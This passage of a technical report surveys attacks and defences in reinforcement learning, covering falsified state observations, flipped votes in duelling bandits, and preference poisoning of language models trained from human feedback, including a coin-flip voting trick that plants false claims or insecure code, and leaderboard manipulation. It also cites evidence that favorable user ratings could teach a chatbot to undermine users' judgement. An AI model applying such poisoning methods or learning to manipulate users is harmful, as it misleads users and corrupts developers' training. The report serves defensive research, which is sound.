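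The upper bound is larger than this by a factor of 1/λ, which can make it useless. With ε = 1%, γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and the rarest state-action pair appearing in 1% of steps, the tampering term is of order 100. The true values of Q lie between −10 and 10, so always answering 0 would guarantee a smaller error. To reduce the term to order 1, ε would have to be about one in a million.

Maity and Mitra point out that if honest rewards have no random noise, the median recovers them exactly after enough visits, because ε is below one half and so most of the observed rewards for each pair are correct. The tampering term then disappears.

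These guarantees also depend on the learner collecting its data with a fixed policy that tries every action in every state. Because this policy doesn't respond to rewards, the adversary cannot steer the learner away from a good action as it can with UCB. The learner may earn little reward while collecting data, and the error bound doesn't include that loss. The learner must also know λ and an upper bound on ε.

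## What if the adversary falsifies the state the learner sees?

In the previous section, the learner sometimes faced false rewards or altered transitions, but it always knew its true state. A self-driving car that gets its position from a satellite signal may not know where it really is. If someone alters the signal so that the reported position is off by two metres, the car's true position doesn't change, but the car steers as if it were two metres away.

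*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP to study this problem. When the true state is s, the adversary may instead show the learner any state in a set B(s), usually made up of states close to s.

1. The adversary, which knows the policy, picks a state ν(s) from B(s).
2. The policy chooses an action as if the state were ν(s).
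3. The true state and the action determine the reward and the next state, as usual.

In the basic model, the adversary always shows the same false state for a given true state. In most experiments, a state is a list of measurements, and the adversary may change each measurement by up to ε.

### Hidden states and changed transitions

In a partially observable MDP, the learner also receives an imperfect signal of its state, but the probability of each signal in a given state is fixed. Here the adversary chooses the signal in response to the learner's policy, so changing the policy may change the signals too. If the adversary's strategy is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary partially observable MDP.

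In a robust MDP, the adversary changes the transitions and the learner sees the true state. This adversary can harm the learner whatever the learner does. An adversary that only falsifies states can affect the learner only by changing its actions, so it has no effect on a policy that acts the same way in all the states the adversary may show for a given true state.

### Guessing and remembering

Suppose the shop supplies a café that always needs either tea or coffee. The shop earns 1 if it offers what the café needs, and the café then needs the other product. Otherwise the shop earns nothing and the need stays the same. The adversary can falsify the shop's record of this need. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a shop that makes a sale in every round earns a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

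| Policy | Worst-case value, tea needed first | Worst-case value, coffee needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Offer what the record shows | 0 | 0 |
| Offer the other product | 0 | 0 |
| Always offer tea | 1 | 0 |
| Always offer coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 |
| Alternate, starting with tea | 100 | 99 |

The first four rows list all the deterministic policies without memory, and none is worth more than 1. Flipping a coin does much better because the choice doesn't depend on the record. Alternating only requires the shop to remember its own last offer, and it does better still, because after an offer of tea the café needs coffee, whether or not it bought the tea.

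In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy without memory is at least as good as every randomized one. Zhang and colleagues proved that this fails when an adversary falsifies the state. They also proved that there may be no single best policy without memory, even among randomized ones.

Their example has three states, and the adversary can show the learner any of them at any time. The learner earns a reward of 1 by moving on from the first state, or by staying in the second or third. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always stays is worth 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first, which it never leaves. A policy that stays or moves on with equal probability is worth 50 from each. Only always staying is worth 100 from the second and third states, so no policy is best from every starting state, and the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

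### Finding the worst adversary

It is much easier to find the worst adversary for a policy that no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues showed that this adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Its action is the false state it shows, and its reward is minus the policy's reward. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

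where π gives the policy's action probabilities and p the true transitions. Starting from any guess for V and repeatedly computing the right-hand side gives the answer, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce the error by a factor of 100.

For larger problems, one can train the adversary by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The learned adversary made the robots run backwards, whereas an earlier attack had made them stop moving. The learned adversary only needed to run the policy, without access to the policy's internal calculations.

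The vulnerability comes only partly from fragile neural networks. In a small grid world from the same paper, the agent followed the best policy, stored exactly in a table. An adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell still steered the agent into a trap repeatedly.

### Making the policy act alike

One defence is to train a policy whose actions hardly change within a permitted set. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. (This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of actions.) In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that an adversary can lower the policy's value by at most

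2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The proof treats the policy under attack as a second policy and applies a known bound on how much the values of two similar policies can differ.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 19,802, but no policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.5%. In practice, the bound is a reason to keep D small. For each state visited in training, the algorithm looks for the permitted false state that changes the policy's action most, then penalizes that change. It can search with noisy gradient steps or calculate bounds on the network's output over all permitted false states.

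In the 2020 experiments, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earned a return of about 3,170 without an attack. The strongest of five attacks, which could shift each normalized measurement by up to 0.075, reduced this to about 730. When trained with the penalty, Hopper earned about 3,520 without an attack and 1,400 under the strongest attack. In the video game Pong, an ordinary agent won 21–0 without an attack but lost 0–21 when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. An agent trained with the penalty still won 21–0 under attack.

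Training on attacked states without the penalty worked badly. A Hopper agent attacked at every training step earned a reward of about 6, even when nobody attacked it after training.

### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues (2021) train an adversary against the current policy, then train the policy against that adversary, and repeat. The policy can also use a network with memory, which was more robust in the experiments. This method did better than the penalty in a few of the four robot tasks, and the two can be combined.

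Training an adversary takes extra computing time. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) avoid training one in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Their method, Advis, calculates how far the permitted false states could move the policy's actions, and uses this to estimate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack. It weights the recorded runs by these probabilities to estimate the return under attack, then tries to increase that return. Because the weights multiply over successive steps, the estimate can reflect harm that builds up during a run, but the weights can also become extremely large or small. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each run and increases ε gradually.

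They compared six defences on three simulated robots, training each for two million steps. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attack found.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg, the 2020 penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial, limits the training loss under attack | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
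| SA-ATLA, the 2021 alternating method | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA, whose adversary picks a bad action to induce | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL, trains a network to estimate worst-case returns | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the highest return under attack on all three robots, but its return without an attack is lower than that of most of the others on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the two policies with the highest returns without an attack have the lowest returns under attack.

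### Keeping a list of possible states

A policy can also use its memory to work out which states are possible. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, study an earlier method that does this in three steps:

1. Keep only the possible states from which the adversary could have produced the current observation.
2. For each action, find its lowest estimated value Q over the remaining states, and choose the action for which this is highest.
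3. Replace each remaining state with the states that the chosen action could lead to.

If the agent knows the permitted sets and the transitions, the true state always stays on the list. The table compares this worst-case rule with ordinary Q-learning. In both grids the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, and in CartPole it balances a pole for up to 500 steps.

| Task and permitted shift | Method | Return without attack | Return under attack |
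|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, one cell | Q-learning | 7 | −612 |
| 5 × 5 grid, one cell | worst-case rule | −687 | −435 |
| Continuous grid, 0.25 | Q-learning | 4.1 | −18.1 |
| Continuous grid, 0.25 | worst-case rule | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| CartPole, 0.05 | Q-learning | 500 | 300 |
| CartPole, 0.05 | worst-case rule | 500 | 459 |

The grid attackers are trained networks, while the CartPole attacker picks the most harmful of 32 random shifts. The CartPole results come from only five training runs per method.

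On the small grid, the defence does more harm than the attack it is meant to stop. Even without an adversary, the agent can only narrow its position to an average of 3.6 cells at each step. Some of these are often next to the bomb, so the agent avoids moves that would be safe from its true position. About 70% of its episodes reach the limit of 1,000 steps, and it loses 1 point of reward at each step. A one-cell shift is very large on a 5 × 5 grid, which probably explains why the defence reduces reward so much less in the other two tasks.

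### Guaranteed returns

A certificate gives a lower bound on the return under every permitted attack, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks failed. For Pong, the 2020 paper proved that no permitted attack would change any of the agent's actions in the recorded games, so the score in those games was guaranteed too. For another game, RoadRunner, it could prove this for only 47.5% of actions. This leaves the return without a guarantee, because one changed action can lead to entirely different states.

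Later methods certify the return directly, by adding random noise to every observation before the policy acts. The noise blurs the difference between a true observation and a shifted one. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the following bound, among others. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, a shift of total length ε changes the distribution of what the policy receives by a total variation distance of at most

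2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected return can then fall by at most this distance times the range of possible returns. For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, σ is 0.2, and the policy averages 90 with the noise but no attack.

| Total shift ε | Largest change in distribution | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 52 |
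| 0.4 | 0.68 | 22 |

The guarantee applies only to the noisy policy, which may perform worse than the original. The average of 90 must also be estimated from simulated runs, so a real certificate subtracts a margin for sampling error.

Here ε covers the whole episode, whereas in the robot experiments it applies to each step separately. An adversary that shifts all four CartPole measurements by 0.05 for 500 steps uses a total of about 2.2. With σ = 0.2, the formula gives no guarantee for a total that large. Li and colleagues also derive their bound for an adversary that changes only the first observation. They cite Kumar and colleagues, who had shown for a similar certificate that any adversary can be reduced to one that uses its whole budget at the start.

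Li and colleagues found that training policies to avoid risk usually raised their certified (guaranteed) return, up to a point. In one task, an agent decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out. A moderately cautious agent repairs it early, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change the decision, but a very cautious agent makes so many unnecessary repairs that its certified return falls.

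### Weak tests

A policy can look robust because the attacker it faced was badly trained. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, while earlier work trained between 30 and about 200. They varied the attackers' learning rates and other settings, and found little overlap between the strongest 5% of settings for each of the six defences. Attackers tuned against one defence can therefore make another look safer than it is.

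Averages over all attackers can mislead too. In one comparison of five agents, the one with the best mean and median still failed catastrophically against some attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst return, or the average over a small share of the strongest attackers. The size of that share can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beats the 2020 penalty when the average covers up to the strongest 2% of attackers, but loses to it when the average covers more.

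The attacker also needs to know which states the agent considers possible. On the small grid, the worst-case rule averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true state. When Venkatesh and colleagues also showed the attackers the agent's list of possible states, the average fell to −435, the figure in the table above. In CartPole, one type of learned attacker never ended an episode in most of its training runs, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The paper leaves this attacker's results out of the main comparison because they would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

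A weak agent can pass a robustness test because it has little return to lose. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences on a lunar landing game and a driving game, with ε up to 0.05. Their score divides the return across all values of ε by the return without an attack, so 1 means no loss. One poorly trained landing agent with no defence scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, because the attacks acted like random noise that occasionally improved its bad landings.

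In the same benchmark, some defences did more harm than the attacks. The strongest attack reduced a good landing agent's score to 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75, but a filter that clips unusual measurements lowered it to −0.85. These attacks calculated their shifts from the policy alone, so an attacker that knew about the averaging might do more damage.

### Adversaries that are too strong to learn from

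A stronger adversary is a better test, but it can ruin training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge that is the only route to the goal. If the adversary hides the agent's position on the bridge, the agent always falls off and never receives the reward it would learn from. Something like this may explain the Hopper agent that earned 6.

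Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack to each situation. Let Q be the best achievable return without an attack and Q* the best achievable return under the strongest attack. The adversary may use only attacks that still allow a well-adapted policy to earn at least

Q* + α(Q − Q*),

where α is between 0 and 1. If Q is 100, Q* is 0 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave 60 within reach. On open ground this permits large shifts, but on the bridge only small ones. The exact values are unknown in large problems, so the algorithm estimates them with neural networks.

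The experiments used HalfCheetah and started from an agent that could already run, with shifts limited to a total length of 0.5 during training. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training with random strengths worked over a wider range, but the adaptive method with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every strength tested and when there was no attack. The experiments covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting.

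### Learning from false states

These experiments measure how well a finished policy withstands false states. They do not show that a learner can find a good policy when an adversary falsifies the states it learns from. Venkatesh and colleagues say that their updates use the true current and next states, although the agent chooses its actions based on the false ones. The algorithm of Schott and colleagues attacks the network that chooses actions, but uses true observations to train the network that judges those actions. Advis learns from runs without an attack.

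The alternating method of 2021 comes closer to this report's setting because the policy learns from runs in which it received false states. But the rewards are genuine, and the adversary is part of the training program, which limits the adversary's strength and sets how long it trains.

In the café example, suppose a real adversary is present during learning and swaps tea and coffee in every record. Q-learning that takes the records as true will soon learn to offer the product the record doesn't show, because that always leads to a sale, so its results look perfect. If the adversary then stops swapping, the shop sells nothing until it has learned the opposite rule, and then the adversary can start swapping again. A learner trained on the true states would avoid this mistake, because its data would show what the café needed at each sale. A simulator can supply those states during training,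 but a shop that learns from live records can't observe them.

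## Do these results hold for systems that learn from people's feedback?

A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers can't observe the true reward either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it asks people which of two answers is better, or collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and trains the model on the results. The theorems about falsified rewards apply to votes with few changes, but they rely on facts that a company rarely knows, such as how many votes are false.

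### Turning choices into rewards

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a hidden reward r. People prefer answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%. The formula also works in reverse, giving the difference in rewards from the votes. If 60% of people prefer the kettle to the lamp, the kettle's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

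In a duelling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms each round and sees only which one wins. Its regret counts how far both arms fall short of the best arm. A round therefore adds no regret only if the learner plays the best arm against itself, which gives it no new information.

Some theorems assume only a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time, and don't require hidden rewards. The remaining arms can even form a cycle, where the lamp beats the toaster, the toaster beats the clock and the clock beats the lamp.

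### What a flipped vote does

An adversary can falsify a comparison only by reversing it, so each flip has size 1 and the budget C is the number of flipped comparisons. No single flip can do as much damage as the huge false rewards that ruin Q-learning. But a flip replaces the true answer with its opposite, and the flipped comparison looks like any other.

Flipped votes distort the estimated rewards most when almost everyone prefers the same answer. Suppose 99% of people prefer one answer, and an adversary flips nine of every 100 votes from that answer to the other. The observed share falls to 90%, and the estimated difference in reward falls from 4.6 to 2.2. If people were evenly split, the same nine flips would move the estimate by only 0.36. Theorists account for this with κ, the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. The slope is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and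 about 0.01 at a difference of 4.6.

If the votes form a fixed dataset, an adversary can plan its flips in advance. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without first estimating their rewards. For a simple class of models, flipping one label changes the training gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. The adversary can therefore look for flips whose vectors add up to the change it wants.

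Flipping results can also steer a learner that chooses its own comparisons. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks RUCB, a version of UCB for duels. The adversary acts only when the learner compares the target arm with another arm, and flips enough results to make the target win most of these duels. With K arms and T rounds, order K log T flips are enough to make the learner play the target in all but order K² log T rounds. Suppose there are ten arms and 500,000 rounds, and the adversary makes the target win 95% of its duels. With the settings used in the paper's simulations and a 1% chance of failure per arm, the formula gives 93 comparisons with each of the other arms, so fewer than 840 flips are enough.

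### Guarantees for duels

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) adapts BARBAR to this problem. In each round, the adversary sees how every possible duel would turn out and can flip any of these results before the learner draws a pair. The learner keeps a current favorite and compares it with a randomly drawn arm, with the draw weighted toward arms that seem nearly as good. If that arm has won most of its duels with the favorite so far, it becomes the new favorite.

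Duels are harder to learn from than ordinary rewards because a duel between two bad arms adds regret without revealing anything about the best one. The tampering term in the regret is of order K²C/Δ, where C counts only the flips in duels that involve the best arm, and Δ is now the smallest amount by which the best arm's chance of beating another arm exceeds one half. With ten arms, 100 such flips and Δ = 0.1, K²C/Δ is 100,000. The learner doesn't need to know C.

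Agarwal and colleagues prove a lower bound of only order C, the same as for ordinary bandits. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later reduced the tampering term to order C, according to a comparison in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024).

If an adversary can set every preference in every round, regret grows faster with the number of rounds. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) compare the learner with the arm with the best average record against all the others. The best possible regret for K arms and T rounds is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for an ordinary bandit with adversarial rewards.

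### When the voter sees both answers

Someone who rates a chatbot reads the answers before voting, so strong corruption is the more realistic model. Di and colleagues study this case. Each answer has d known features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and the learner knows σ. As in linear bandits, the learner gives less weight to observations it is uncertain about, but the uncertainty now concerns the difference between the two answers' features. The regret is of order

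(d√T + dC)/κ,

and some choices of σ make this unavoidable.

For the Bradley–Terry model, a second algorithm removes κ from the term that grows with T. It can't remove κ from the tampering term, because the adversary can use its flips on comparisons where people nearly agree. Suppose there are ten features, a million comparisons and 100 flips, and no option is preferred more than 88% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first algorithm's regret bound is about 105,000 and the second's is about 30,000. If options can be preferred up to 99.75% of the time, a term in the second bound that doesn't depend on T or C rises to about 150 million, more than the largest possible regret.

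Lyu and colleagues also propose a defence for a known budget that widens RUCB's margins. Its regret grew sublinearly in simulations of up to a million rounds. But the proof applies only after exp(K⁴/a²) rounds, where K is the number of arms and a is a setting of the algorithm. With two arms and a = 0.6, as in the simulations, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

### Whole sequences of actions

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend the weights to problems with changing states. After each of K episodes, a person compares what the learner did with one fixed reference sequence, and an adversary may flip the answer after seeing it. The aim is to maximize the average return over the worst share α of episodes, which matters when rare failures are costly. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is of order

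(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

With α = 0.2, the tampering term is five times as large as it is for the ordinary average (α = 1), because an episode in the worst fifth can count up to five times as much. If the learner has to estimate the transitions, it needs observations of them that the adversary has not tampered with.

In simulations with 6,000 short episodes, 20 flips and four kinds of attack, the weighted learner had an average regret of 2,600 to 2,700. A version that used wider margins instead of weights had an average regret of 5,400 to 5,500. A learner with no protection sometimes did better than the protected ones because it was less cautious. But its confidence sets were unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed to contain the true reward parameters in every run.

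| Result | When the adversary flips | Budget C | Preference model | Tampering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | before the learner draws a pair | unknown | a Condorcet winner exists | K²C/Δ |
| Di and colleagues | after seeing the pair and the vote | known upper limit | linear rewards, known σ | dC/κ |
| Ni and Lai | after seeing the sequence and the vote | known upper limit | linear rewards that add up over steps, known σ | dC/(κα) |

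### Votes that change a language model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one person's votes can change a language model for everyone. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but can't write the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false statement comes up.

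In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the attack. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would miss the attack.

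Honest votes gave little protection. When 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of questions. The ordinary votes were about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the attacker. If all the votes had concerned the same two arms, 100 false ones could have shifted the average by only about 1%. Uncertainty weights should help when few honest votes cover the attacker's subject, though they would also slow learning from honest votes about new subjects.

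The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In tests with up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it knew before when asked about the invented animal or the news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where only 200 poisoned examples led the model to write code with a known security flaw in 60% of programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favor something it can already do is easier than making it accept a new fact.

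The training method matters too. With DPO, the reported rates were only 11% for multiple-choice questions, relative to the untrained model, and 5% for open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar limit when 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset were poisoned to make a model express negative views about AI. The trained models learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to their written answers. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely.

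These experiments simulated the votes and used open models. Commercial services may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test.

### Evidence from working services

The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. Lykouris and colleagues and Di and Gu mention click fraud and fake ratings as reasons to study corruption, but their papers are theoretical and don't measure how common either is. The evidence that such attacks are possible is much stronger than the evidence on how often they succeed.

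An attacker can manipulate feedback without adding false votes. On the website LMArena, people write a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote, and the votes determine a public ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests an attack on a dataset of these votes. The attack finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest, then adds up to 10,000 comparisons in that language, about 10% of the total, by copying real comparisons with their original results.

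For example, a model might win half of 5,000 comparisons and then 70% of 5,000 new ones in its best language. Its overall win rate rises to 60%, even though every vote is honest. No label has changed, so C is zero, and a defence against flipped votes has nothing to correct. The new prompts can also bias later tests that reuse them.

Honest votes can be a poor guide to the real reward as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with the chatbot Claude. Users tended to give favorable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations that might undermine their judgement or control over their decisions. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a different answer. Still, a model trained on these ratings could learn to do something harmful even without an adversary.

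### Which theorems still apply

The lower bounds apply directly. A system that learns from votes may face a simple duelling bandit problem, so no method can guarantee a loss smaller than these bounds in general.

The upper bounds are easiest to apply when a service ranks a modest number of products and can limit the number of false votes. Di and colleagues show that a service that doesn't know C can prepare for √T flips, as in a linear bandit. For a million comparisons, that is 1,000 flips, which five attackers could reach with 200 votes each. If every account were limited to ten votes, they would need 100 accounts to cast as many. An older gradient method for duels also tolerates some unknown corruption, but *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) shows that with the settings this requires, its regret on uncorrupted data can be of order T^(3/4) or more.

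The same bounds hold for several attackers if C counts all their false votes, because a single adversary could have cast them all. The bounds can be too pessimistic when attackers want opposite results, because their false votes may partly cancel out while C still counts every one.

Companies usually collect votes for some time before they retrain a model, so the learner receives votes late. The closest online theorem, in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026), allows votes to be both late and false. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, and C is the number of flipped votes. D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. In batches of 1,000, a vote waits about 500 rounds on average. With ten features and a million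 rounds, this delay adds about 224,000 to the bound if it is adversarial, but only 5,000 if it is random. Regular batches are probably much less harmful than the worst case. The learner also needs limits on the total delay and the number of flips to choose its weights.

Other methods protect each batch separately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO for a dataset with a limited number of flipped preference labels. It also cites a 2025 proof that an adversary who can only add comparisons may need to add many. But protecting each batch separately doesn't bound the loss over many rounds of retraining, because the retrained model generates the answers for the next batch and attackers can react to those answers.

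Uncertainty weights are only a suggested defence for large language models. The proofs assume that rewards are linear in a fixed list of features, but training changes how a language model represents its answers. The learner in the proofs also chooses which answers to compare so that it learns quickly, whereas a chatbot's users choose the prompts and often see only one answer.

It is also hard to check whether a defence works, because nobody sees the clean reward. A company could ask trusted people to vote again on a sample of comparisons, much as a bandit learner can check some of its rewards, but honest people often disagree. If 60% prefer the kettle, two honest voters disagree 48% of the time. If an adversary flips a third of the kettle's wins, the majority reverses, yet trusted voters disagree with the recorded votes only slightly more often, 52% of the time. Comparing the totals works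 much better, since 100 trusted votes are usually enough to tell 60% from 40%. However, this requires many votes on the same pair of answers, and a chatbot may never show the same pair twice.
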